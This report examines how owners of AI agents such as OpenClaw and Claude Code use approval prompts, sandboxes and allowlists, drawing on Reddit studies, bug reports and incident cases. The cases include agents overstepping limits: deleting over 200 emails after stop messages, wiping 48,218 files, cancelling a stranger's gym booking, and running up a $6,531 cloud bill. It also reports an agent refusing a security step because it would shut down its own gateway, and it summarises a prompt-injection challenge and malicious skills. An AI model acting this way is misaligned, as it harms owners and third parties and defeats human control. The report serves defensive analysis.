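On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, so the June figures predate this change. In auto mode, Claude Code also suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one for any Python script, so that commands can't skip the classifier. The rules stay in the settings file, where a scan of public files would still count them, and apply again if the user switches modes. Kapner and colleagues scanned in September, so some of the grants they found may have had no effect for many of the people using them.

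OpenClaw has published no comparable numbers. Its maintainers write that prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them, and that after a few minutes "users flip on YOLO mode so work can continue". They give no count or source for this, but they hear from many users and have little reason to exaggerate a problem with their own product. Their remark also fits Anthropic's figures.

It can apply only to owners who had first turned approval prompts on or installed a plugin that adds them, and they are presumably some of the more cautious owners. If many of them stop using the prompts within minutes, a survey that asked whether owners had ever set up prompts would greatly overstate how many still use them.

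Prompts are also probably rarer in OpenClaw than they were in Claude Code, because OpenClaw leaves them off by default. Claude Code had them on by default, and a quarter of sessions still started without any. Unless OpenClaw owners are much more cautious than programmers, well over a quarter of them probably run without prompts. The Claude Code figures can't narrow this down further, because a programmer who skips prompts is often working on code with saved earlier versions, while an OpenClaw owner may be giving the agent access to an inbox.

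## Issue trackers and forum posts: what users report about control

Owners who write about OpenClaw online tend to like setting limits before a task and dislike questions that interrupt it. Commenters often advise others to restrict their agents, while some owners describe giving theirs more and more access. Most of this evidence comes from two studies of Reddit posts. Bug reports help explain why particular controls annoy people or fail, but neither the reports nor the studies can show how many owners use a control.

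### How 25,000 posts became 162

For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected more than 25,000 posts published between January and July 2026 on 13 Reddit forums about OpenClaw and closely related subjects. With comments, the collection had 175,984 entries, too many to read, so two language models screened the posts, with instructions designed to let doubtful ones through. Both models flagged 1,218 posts. People reviewed these and kept 162 that described a concrete security concern.

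The team also collected 358 issues with a security label from OpenClaw's issue tracker, the public list of bug reports and requests on GitHub. They kept the 180 that described a concrete weakness, about half of the total. Of these, 43 were open at the time and 137 were closed. A closed issue isn't necessarily fixed, since maintainers also close duplicates and reports they reject.

Two reviewers judged each item independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed exactly on 95.1% of the posts and 97.2% of the issues. These figures cover only the items the team kept, so they don't measure how consistently the reviewers rejected the other 1,056 posts.

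To check for missed posts, the team read 200 that both models had rejected and found none that were relevant. That sample is too small to rule out many missed posts. If one in every 100 rejected posts had been relevant, a sample of 200 would still have contained none about 13% of the time. At that rate, the models would have missed about 240 relevant posts, more than the 162 in the study. Akhond and colleagues sensibly treat their counts as lower bounds.

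### What the reports were about

The researchers matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. They found 521 weaknesses of 59 types and grouped them into eight categories.

| Category | Weaknesses | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | An exposed gateway or overly broad permissions |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Private chats or files in the agent's output |
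| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside text that changes what the agent does |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | Unsafe skills and plugins |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Poorly protected passwords and keys |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Services open to the internet |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | Runaway tasks that use up paid credit |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs, alerts or approvals |

The percentages are shares of weaknesses, not of posts or owners. The 162 Reddit posts yielded 329 weaknesses, about two each, while the 180 GitHub issues yielded 192, about one each. A post that lists many worries therefore has more weight in the percentages than a post that describes a single bad experience.

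The posts also vary in how directly they reflect experience. One owner complained that their agent had sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another post repeated a figure of more than 900 exposed gateways, which is not evidence about its author's own agent. Akhond and colleagues state that they did not confirm that any of the reported weaknesses could be exploited.

The large share of reports about access is good evidence that people worry about what agents can reach and who can reach the agents. The small share about monitoring is harder to interpret, because an owner without logs may never find out there was anything to report.

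### The advice owners give one another

The 162 posts had 1,787 comments. A language model flagged 462 of them as possibly containing security advice, and human reviewers kept the 315 that made concrete recommendations. These contained 543 separate suggestions.

| Type of advice | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (giving the agent only the access it needs) | 27% | Give the agent a GitHub login that can only propose changes |
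| Isolation | 17% | Run it in a container with read-only permissions |
| Monitoring | 14% | Record what the agent did so that people can check later |
| Care with skills and plugins | 12% | Write your own skills |
| Protection of passwords and keys | 10% | Don't use real credentials in experiments |
| Human approval | 10% | Have the agent ask before it changes anything |
| Network limits | 10% | Keep the gateway off the public internet |

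Most of this advice is sound and largely matches what security specialists recommend, but it doesn't show what people actually do. Someone who tells a stranger to use a container may run OpenClaw directly on a laptop, and the stranger may ignore the advice. The comments also come from discussions of security problems, where people are especially likely to recommend caution. Someone who listed five precautions in one comment would count five times.

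One commenter quoted by Akhond and colleagues describes a personal habit of having the agent check first and then approving each change. The habit may rely only on a written instruction, which the harness does not enforce.

Commenters recommended limiting access nearly three times as often as requiring human approval. That seems the right priority, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved, although there is no evidence that the commenters had that result in mind.

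Akhond and colleagues argue that users repeat this advice to make up for missing or weak safeguards. This is only partly convincing, because OpenClaw already has a sandbox, allowlists and approval prompts, though an ordinary installation leaves them off. People may be repeating the advice because other owners don't know about these controls or find them too hard to set up. More safeguards would do little for those owners, but stricter defaults or simpler settings might help a lot.

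### How complaints changed the approval prompts

Some complaints have led to better controls. In issue #23939, approval requests were hard to see, so users had difficulty checking an action before it ran. According to Akhond and colleagues, the fix displayed pending actions in OpenClaw's browser interface and required explicit approval. Issue #27697 led to better logging, because poor records had made prompt injection hard to detect.

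Approval requests have also become easier to receive. When OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot, the project described the browser interface and the Mac app as the places to answer them. By July, it could also send a request to the chat where the task began or in a private message to the approver. This helps owners who run the agent on a machine without a screen.

GitLab's *Exec approval display truncation could hide the command being approved* (2026) describes a flaw in which the approval screen could show only part of a very long command, so an owner could read everything on the screen and still approve something harmful.

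These cases show that complaints can lead to changes, but not how often they do, because Akhond and colleagues chose the issues as illustrations and did not trace what happened to all 180.

### How 73,093 posts rated the agent

Ma and colleagues studied what matters to people who use OpenClaw, including security. They searched Reddit for "openclaw", "clawdbot" and "moltbot", and found 1,100,308 posts and comments from January 31 to April 26, 2026. Screening for first-person accounts left 187,479. They used GPT-5 mini to label each one, and 73,093 had all the required labels.

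The labels covered which value was at stake for the writer (such as privacy or affordability), which part of the agent the post was about, and whether the value was met. Where possible, the model also labeled a consequence for the writer, such as saved time or extra work. A post can therefore appear in several rows below. The approximate counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Subject of the post | Posts | Value met |
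|---|---|---|
| All posts | 73,093 | 54.6% |
| Values about what the agent may reach | About 7,200 | 44.4% |
| Values about reviewing what it does | About 7,100 | 53.9% |
| Approval gates and other points where the user steps in | About 2,000 | 67.7% |
| Logs and other ways to see what it did | About 2,200 | 56.4% |
| Supervision work, as a consequence | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Exposure to risk, as a consequence | 1,026 | 10.7% |

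Posts about the agent's reach were more negative than average. Values related to reach were met 10.8 percentage points less often than expected, even after adjusting for some parts of OpenClaw attracting more complaints than others. This was the largest shortfall among the study's six groups of values.

Most of the risks people described in these posts involved access they had granted, not harm they had suffered. One person was afraid to connect the agent to company data. Another said that OpenClaw's default settings accept connections from anyone who finds the machine's address. This is not true of an ordinary installation, although Ma and colleagues repeat it as fact. Mistaken posts like this one can still be good evidence that users are worried, even though they are poor evidence about the software.

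"Met" also means that the writer seemed satisfied, not that the agent was safe. An owner who gives the agent every password and is happy with the results could count as a success.

The model's labels contain errors. Six people checked them on 400 posts, and the model did well on common categories but less well on some rare ones. Its performance on the full collection may be worse, because the checkers could see the model's labels before making their own decisions and the team had used the same 400 posts to develop its categories. A difference of a few points between rows may come only from labelling errors, but the gap between 67.7% and 29.4% is probably too large for them to explain alone.

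### Why approval gates do better than supervision

Posts about approval gates were mostly positive, while posts about the work of supervising were mostly negative. Ma and colleagues attribute this difference to when users have to act. For example, one user let the agent handle outreach emails but required a person to approve each one before it went out. This was a single decision at a predictable point, and the user could do something else until then.

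Approval requests in the middle of a task were less welcome. One user complained about repeated permission prompts on a Mac Mini for things they had already told the agent to do, and thought this meant the setup was faulty. Another ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the approval requests never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to approve each step. But a user who could watch the agent's actions without having to respond called the display "a huge sanity saver".

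The researchers recommend that an approval stay valid within the scope the user agreed to, and that approval requests appear wherever the user normally talks to the agent. OpenClaw has made progress on the second recommendation. The first involves a harder trade-off, because an approval that lasts longer also covers more actions the user hasn't seen.

This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The team read 240 excerpts closely, 20 for each of the two most common consequences in each group of values. Supervision work was never among the top two, so none of the excerpts came from the 1,914 posts labelled that way. The labels may also account for part of the gap, because people seldom mention the effort of supervising unless it bothers them. Posts in that category would tend to be negative even if most owners found supervision easy.

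### Owners who give the agent more access

Ma and colleagues found that users who valued the agent's independence tended to let it do more over time. One planned to give the agent a phone number and a debit card. Another, who had no coding knowledge, wanted it to open programs and search the web on its own. Of the six groups of values in the study, this one was met most often, in 77.3% of posts.

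This theme comes from a close reading of 40 excerpts, not from a count. The excerpts are from posts in which people cared about the agent acting on its own, so they were likely to want it to do more. In the posts about reach, other users described setting limits first. One had put OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from personal files, and another used only models on their own hardware for internal material.

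The same owner can have both habits. An owner might start with an empty server and later connect an email account, a calendar and a bank card. By then the server protects much less than it did at first, even though nobody has changed its settings. A survey of owners just after installation would not show this.

After repeated failures, users in the posts often kept using the agent but switched models or gave it easier tasks.

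### Guidance for people without technical training

Much of the advice on Reddit assumes that the reader can set up a container or a restricted login. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, try to help people who can't. They recommend seven steps:

- Run OpenClaw under a standard user account, not an administrator's.
- Install skills only from ClawHub and scan them first.
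- Turn on the sandbox.
- Back up files and require confirmation before risky actions.
- Keep passwords and keys out of chats.
- Pay for the model with prepaid credit.
- Back up before updating, and wait three to five days unless the update fixes a security flaw.

The advice to use prepaid credit is especially good for beginners, because the service stops when the money runs out and the owner doesn't have to understand or watch anything. The advice on updates is harder to follow, because the owner has to read the release notes and work out what kind of update each one is.

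The guide also wrongly states that, since versions 2026.3.31 and 2026.4.1, OpenClaw has automatically run commands in a sandbox whenever the necessary software is present. OpenClaw's documentation describes the sandbox as off by default, and the researchers' test on Linux showed it as missing or off. The guide does tell readers to turn the sandbox on, but someone who believed it was automatic might not check.

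To make the steps easier, Zheng and colleagues wrote a skill called Aegis4All. The owner types `safe check` to get a security score out of 100, `inject rules` to add safety rules to the agent's instructions, and `show guide` for help with repairs. The security check runs OpenClaw's own audit and some additional checks, such as whether the owner has backups. The 146 lines of rules are only text for the model to read, so it may not follow them.

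The skill couldn't complete the guide's first step. On both test computers, the agent refused to move OpenClaw to a standard user account because that would have shut down its own gateway. An owner would have to do this by hand, which may well be the hardest of the seven steps for a beginner.

The researchers then tried the skill with ten people who had no background in computing. All ten completed the scan and made at least one repair, but only six completed all the repairs. Those six were among the seven who said they basically understood the instructions; the other three found them confusing. The average security score rose from 67.75 to 83.30.

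This is encouraging, but the score measures how well an installation matches the skill's own checklist, not how well it resists an attack. The study had no comparison group using OpenClaw's audit command alone. Only one of the ten participants had previous experience with agents of this kind, so the results are better evidence of whether beginners can follow instructions than of what owners do at home. Participants' confidence in changing settings rose from 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5, but it was still the lowest of the eight items on the questionnaire.

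### Problems with the control tools

Users also report bugs in the control tools themselves, including NemoClaw. Some problems are to be expected, since NVIDIA still described NemoClaw on GitHub in May as an early version that was not ready for production.

*NemoClaw + Telegram*, a report by 95256155o, describes installing NemoClaw on a computer that already ran OpenClaw. Telegram stopped working, and the bot appeared to be typing forever. NemoClaw's list of programs allowed to make network connections included `openclaw` but not Node.js, the program OpenClaw runs inside, so the rules blocked the assistant they were meant to support. The user found the cause with help from Claude Opus 4.6. Adding Node.js to the list fixes the problem but also loosens the rule, because other programs in the sandbox can run on Node.js too.

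In a second report, a user called dinuduke found the opposite problem. NemoClaw's documentation described limits on the kinds of request an agent could send to GitHub, but the policy file gave it full access. An owner would probably notice the broken Telegram connection within minutes, but the missing GitHub limits could go unnoticed for months because everything appears to work.

NemoClaw can also ask for the same approval twice. According to NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval before an AI agent* (2026), permission to contact a new site survives a restart but disappears when the owner deletes and recreates the sandbox. Some repairs in NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* involve recreating the sandbox, so an owner who follows them may have to approve the same sites again, the kind of repetition that annoyed people on Reddit.

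The very long troubleshooting guide covers missing programs, too little memory, occupied network ports and company firewalls that stop the installation. On Linux, it tells owners to give their account access to Docker, which it warns amounts to control of the whole machine. The guide's length is partly a sign of good support, since many small tools have hardly any, but someone who needed help with Aegis4All's instructions would struggle with this guide.

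Updates can cause trouble too. MyClaw, a newsletter for OpenClaw owners, reported that the project's rapid security work had brought "painful regressions", meaning that things that used to work had stopped working. It did not say how many there were or how many involved controls. NemoClaw required Node.js 22.16 in May, but its later troubleshooting guide lists 22.19, so a computer that was ready in the spring might fail the same check in the autumn.

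Abandonment is harder to recognise. In May, after about two months without a change to SecureClaw's code, beam gave the project a "velocity" score of 0.05 out of 10 and labelled it "stable". That label could mean that the plugin was finished or that its two contributors had stopped working on it.

The number of open issues is an unreliable measure of a tool's problems. Maintainers of Pi, the framework on which OpenClaw is built, were receiving 30 to 50 AI-generated issues a day, according to MyClaw, and tightened their rules for contributors. OpenClaw's maintainers closed more than half of its security reports as invalid. A popular tool can therefore accumulate many worthless reports, while a plugin with ten users may have none.

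### Who doesn't write

Reddit and GitHub over-represent people who enjoy discussing software. The posts Ma and colleagues studied come from OpenClaw's first few months of wide popularity. Neither Reddit study counts individual owners, so one frustrated person could have written dozens of the posts. Owners in mainland China probably wrote few of them because Reddit is blocked there, although several Chinese companies sell products based on OpenClaw. Businesses may discuss their problems privately.

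Reporting a bug also takes some effort. OpenClaw's "Report a bug" link opens a public GitHub form with only a template and a standard title filled in. The program doesn't attach the error message, which protects private information, but the owner then has to work out what went wrong and describe it in public. Non-technical owners, who may need the most help, are the least likely to do this.

Some of the most serious problems are deliberately kept off public issue trackers and forums. NVIDIA, for example, asks anyone who finds a security flaw in NemoClaw to report it privately. Other failures go unreported because nobody has noticed them, such as the leak of a password that the thief hasn't used yet.

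A lack of complaints is poor evidence that a tool works. Owners who never turned on a control have no false blocks to report, and those who turned it off after problems may not have told anyone. A guard plugin that fails to block anything will also draw very few complaints.

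## Incident reports: which controls were missing, off or ineffective

Incident reports describe in detail what agents did but often omit which controls were on. In two of the six cases below, OpenClaw agents harmed someone without any attacker involved, and the published accounts of both cases don't establish whether the approval prompts were on.

The table gives one relevant control for each case. "Missing" means the control didn't exist or couldn't apply, and "off" means the operator could have used it and didn't.

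| Case (2026) | What was within reach | Harm | Relevant control | State | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed gateways, January | Keys, logins and chat histories | A researcher could read them; theft unconfirmed | Gateway authentication | On but ineffective | Yes, if it had covered these connections |
| Malicious skills, January and February | Whatever the agent could use | Hundreds of harmful skills; number of victims unknown | Isolation of skills from the agent | Missing | Partly |
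| Deleted emails, February | An inbox and a shell | More than 200 emails deleted | Approval prompts | Unknown | Very probably |
| Fake installer, March | The whole computer | About 180 downloads; number of victims unknown | OpenClaw's sandbox and prompts | Missing | No |
| Cloud bill, May | An Amazon cloud account | A bill of $6,531.30 | A login with limited rights | Off | Probably |
| Gym waitlist, August | A gym's booking system | Another member lost a place | Approval prompts | Unknown | Perhaps |

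### An instruction to wait

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used OpenClaw to manage email. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent did well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue then connected a larger, real inbox and asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails.

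Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced Yue's posts and described the screenshots. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it kept running shell commands to clear the inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. One command referred to moving emails to the trash, so she may have been able to recover some of them.

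Yue blamed compaction, in which a harness shortens a conversation that has become too long for the model. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation but relies on press coverage. It misquotes the instruction as a ban on deleting any emails and incorrectly says that the agent deleted the entire inbox.

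Compaction could plausibly explain the first deletions, but not the ignored messages, which Yue sent while the agent was already deleting. OpenClaw may have held them until the current run ended, or the model may have received them and carried on. Either way, typing "stop" into the chat did not work as an emergency stop. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but that promise is no more binding than the original instruction.

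### The same inbox with a block in code

OpenClaw already had approval prompts for shell commands in February. If they had been on and the mail program had not been on the allowlist, the gateway would have held the first deletion and asked Yue to approve it. Compaction could not have removed the approval requirement, because OpenClaw stores it in a settings file and checks it outside the model. Yue might not have seen the request on her phone, because OpenClaw's documentation did not yet describe answering requests in a chat. But if OpenClaw handled unanswered requests then as it does now, it would have refused the deletion.

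An allowlist could have undone this protection. The agent searched the mail with a command-line program called `gog`, and an owner tired of approving harmless searches might have allowed every `gog` command, including any that delete. The screenshots would then look much the same as if prompts had been off. Given OpenClaw's defaults, it is more likely that prompts were off, but recording the control as "unknown" is more accurate.

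A guard plugin could also have blocked deletions, although plugins couldn't ask for approval until the end of March. A mail login that could read but not delete would have been simpler and stronger, if the mail program supported one. Yue wanted suggestions first and deletions later, so she could have switched to a login that allowed deletion after reading the list. Forgetting to grant that access would have been a much smaller problem than losing 200 emails, though she would also have had to remember to switch back afterwards.

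Written rules can still be useful. In June, Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which people emailed an OpenClaw test agent to try to extract a secret. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6, and its prompt included rules against disclosing credentials or obeying commands in emails. Nobody got the secret in 6,000 attempts. The challenge cost the organiser $500 in model use and led Google to suspend the organiser's account.

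The challenge is a rare published example in which harm didn't happen. It doesn't show how much the rules contributed, because Opus 4.6 may have resisted most of the emails without them, and Willison gives much of the credit to the way AI companies now train their models. It also tested whether an agent would follow strangers' instructions, which is a different danger from losing its owner's instructions, as Yue's agent did.

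### Two later deletions and their backups

Two cases from the autumn involved Anthropic's software rather than OpenClaw, but the first resembles Yue's. In September, a developer told Claude Code to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), ten tasks went well. In the eleventh, the agent deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes because it mistook folders that pointed to the originals for part of the test copy. Here the agent apparently still had the instruction but misjudged what its command would affect. Asking the user to approve the command might not have helped, because the user could easily have made the same mistake about the folders.

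Yue had reasonable grounds for some trust after weeks with the test inbox, as did this developer after ten good tasks. But neither had tested the condition that later caused the failure. Yue's test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, and none of the developer's ten tasks included a clean-up that followed the pointers.

The developer used version control to keep earlier versions of the files, but these were on the same computer, and the agent deleted them too. In November, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who had asked it to renumber pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which the agent couldn't reach.

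A backup lets the owner restore deleted files whether the cause was a lost instruction, a bad command or a malicious skill, so the owner doesn't have to predict which. It can't prevent the deletion or undo a password leak. For ordinary owners worried about losing files, it is probably the best protection for the effort, provided the agent can't access it.

### Malicious skills and a fake installer

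The security company Koi (2026) found that 341 of the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, about 12%, were malicious. By February 16, it had found 824 among more than 10,700, or under 8%. Some of the new malicious skills posed as security scanners, so an owner looking for a control tool could have installed malware instead.

Secure Blink attributes 335 of the first 341 malicious skills to the ClawHavoc campaign and dates the first uploads to January 27. Steinberger added a way for users to report skills only after the findings became public on February 2 and 3. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, blames the lack of isolation between skills and the agent. According to HackingPassion, a sandbox for skills was still only planned in early February.

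OpenClaw's ordinary sandbox, which already existed, could have kept a skill's commands away from the owner's saved passwords, but not from accounts the agent was already using. Nobody knows how many of the people affected had turned it on. The scanners ClawHub uses now would probably catch some of these skills, though they miss many problems of other kinds.

Trend Micro studied a related group of malicious skills and found that their code remained in ClawHub's GitHub repository and on other skill sites after ClawHub had taken them down. Removing a skill from the registry therefore protects only people who install from the registry.

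The fake installer reached people even earlier, before they had an agent to control. On March 3, someone uploaded a package to npm that posed as an installer for OpenClaw. *GhostClaw Unmasked* (Palas, 2026), a report by the security company JFrog, describes how the package stole passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and message history, and gave the attacker lasting remote access to the computer. OpenClaw's sandbox and prompts limit only what OpenClaw does, so they had no effect on this separate program. An owner could have avoided the package by copying the installation command from OpenClaw's documentation.

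The Hacker News (2026) reported 178 downloads while the package was still available. Samer's *OpenClaw npm Malware* counts these downloads as 178 infected machines. Some of the downloads were probably automated, and some people may have stopped before the installation finished, so the number of victims could be far below 178.

### Open gateways

On January 25, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, according to MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. The researcher could read the credentials for connected apps and make agents use their skills. According to rekt.news, the exposed data included keys for Anthropic and OpenAI, logins for Telegram and Slack, and months of conversations. On one server, any visitor could have linked a device to the owner's Signal account, and Signal's encryption would then have given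 no protection.

OpenClaw had authentication but trusted connections from its own machine. Some owners had put another web server in front of it, which made every visitor look local, so OpenClaw let strangers in. The table therefore lists authentication as on but ineffective, although some of the exposed gateways may have had none. According to HackingPassion, version 2026.1.29 made authentication mandatory. Owners who upgraded also needed to replace any keys that strangers might have copied.

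PromptRiskDB's copy of MITRE's record, *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, classifies this case as an exercise. The case shows what a thief could have taken but does not establish that a theft occurred.

### A $6,531 bill

In May, an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a network run by hobbyists. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, an account by the network engineer Lan Tian, reports that the operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30. The agent may not have been an OpenClaw agent.

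The operator could have created a login that allowed only a few small machines. Billing alerts would have done much less, because they run about a day behind spending (InfoQ, 2026), which is as long as the agent was running. Prepaid credit for the language model, which Zheng and colleagues recommend, would have stopped the agent only when the credit ran out, and would not have capped Amazon's charges for machines already running.

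OpenClaw owners have described smaller losses from the heartbeat, a regular check for pending tasks. Notebookcheck reports that one owner's agent made about 25 checks overnight at roughly $0.75 each, or about $19 in total. Each check sent the model 120,000 tokens of context to find out whether there was anything to do. Suzuki Shoten's *Part 3. OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong*, a first-hand account of another runaway agent, says that OpenClaw had no built-in way to detect the problem. Prepaid credit would work well here because the owner is paying only for the model.

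### The gym waitlist

In August, an Australian software developer asked OpenClaw to book gym classes. The agent found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed. The developer was fourth on the waitlist for another class, and he then asked whether the agent could move him up. According to Information Age, the agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list, describing this as a test, and then couldn't restore that person's place.

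The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government intelligence and security agency, responded the day after the story appeared. ASD (2026) recommends that people limit what agents can access and review what the agents do, particularly when it affects other people. An approval prompt might have helped if it had shown that the action would cancel a stranger's place. But OpenClaw's command prompts show the command itself, and someone who had just asked to move up the list might have approved a technical request to the gym's website without understanding it. An allowlist of websites would not have helped, since the agent needed the gym's site to do its job. The gym's software could have prevented the harm by checking whose booking the agent was cancelling.

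Some readers doubted the story because the owner works for a company that sells AI products. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a test that makes it more believable. The security firm Aikido built an imitation of the booking system and ran OpenClaw on it ten times with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent broke the booking limit in nine runs and cancelled another user's reservation in two. The test shows that the agent could have done what the owner described, but not whether it did or how the owner had set it up.

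Steinberger told Information Age that the same thing could happen with any harness and that the latest models from leading companies usually refuse such actions. Anthropic had already released at least one model newer than Opus 4.6, so using a newer model might have been the most effective control. But models that only usually refuse don't reliably protect the other people on the waitlist.

### Which incidents become public

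The public rarely hears about incidents that a control prevented. If an approval prompt had stopped Yue's agent at the first email, she would probably have told nobody. So even a control that works nearly every time can have a public record made up mostly of failures.

Unusual victims also get more attention. Fortune (2026) described Yue as the most talked-about person at Meta for a day, largely because an alignment director had lost control of an agent. Someone in an unrelated job who lost 200 emails the same way might have told only a few friends. Official reports cover only some computers. In March, WASOC, a cybersecurity centre in Western Australia, said it had received no reports of anyone exploiting a critical flaw on the state government's networks (*OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities*, 2026). This is mildly reassuring about those networks but provides almost no evidence about home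 computers.

Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection. Koi also promotes its scanner, Clawdex, in its report on malicious skills, and Trend Micro assures its customers in its report that they are protected. PointGuard AI, a security vendor, runs an incident tracker whose entries end with the company's perspective. Docker, which sells container software, has published a series on agents that caused damage while running without isolation.

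These companies have also found many of the problems, and anyone can check Koi's findings by examining the skills it reported as malicious. Their choice of what to investigate is harder to correct for, because they have good reason to study malware and exposed servers, which their products address, and little reason to study an agent that misunderstands its owner. Counting published incidents by cause would therefore exaggerate the share that involve attackers.

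Incident outcomes can also mislead when nobody knows how common a control is. If 90% of owners left approval prompts off and the prompts did nothing, about 90% of incidents would still happen with prompts off. The prompts would then look like excellent protection to anyone who studied only the incidents. To tell whether prompts help, researchers would need to know how many unharmed owners used them, and they don't have that figure. They also lack a reliable count of running agents, so they can't calculate how often incidents happen.

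### What incident databases record

Public databases could help by recording the state of controls in a standard way, but none of the three that cover these cases appears to have a field for it. The AI Incident Database entry on the gym case lists who developed and deployed the system, which systems were involved and who was harmed. MITRE's record of the exposed gateways mainly describes the steps of the attack. The OECD's monitor gives an AI-generated summary and a reason for classifying the event as an incident or a hazard.

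The summaries can obscure details needed to judge controls. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says that the agent ignored "a critical safety rule set by the user". A reader could think that Yue had turned on a control and it had failed, but she had only given the agent an instruction in a chat. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026) attributes leaks from more than 1,800 installations to "inadequate security controls", but doesn't name a control or distinguish data that strangers could read from data they took.

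Ordinary users sometimes give more detail about the condition of controls. One unverified Reddit post studied by Akhond and colleagues described an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, unencrypted credentials and poor logs.

A database could record the version of OpenClaw, the permission mode, the sandbox mode and whether the owner had changed any of them. Owners could supply much of this by attaching the output of `openclaw security audit`, after removing anything private. They would need to run it before changing any settings, which is hard to do while an agent is deleting their email.
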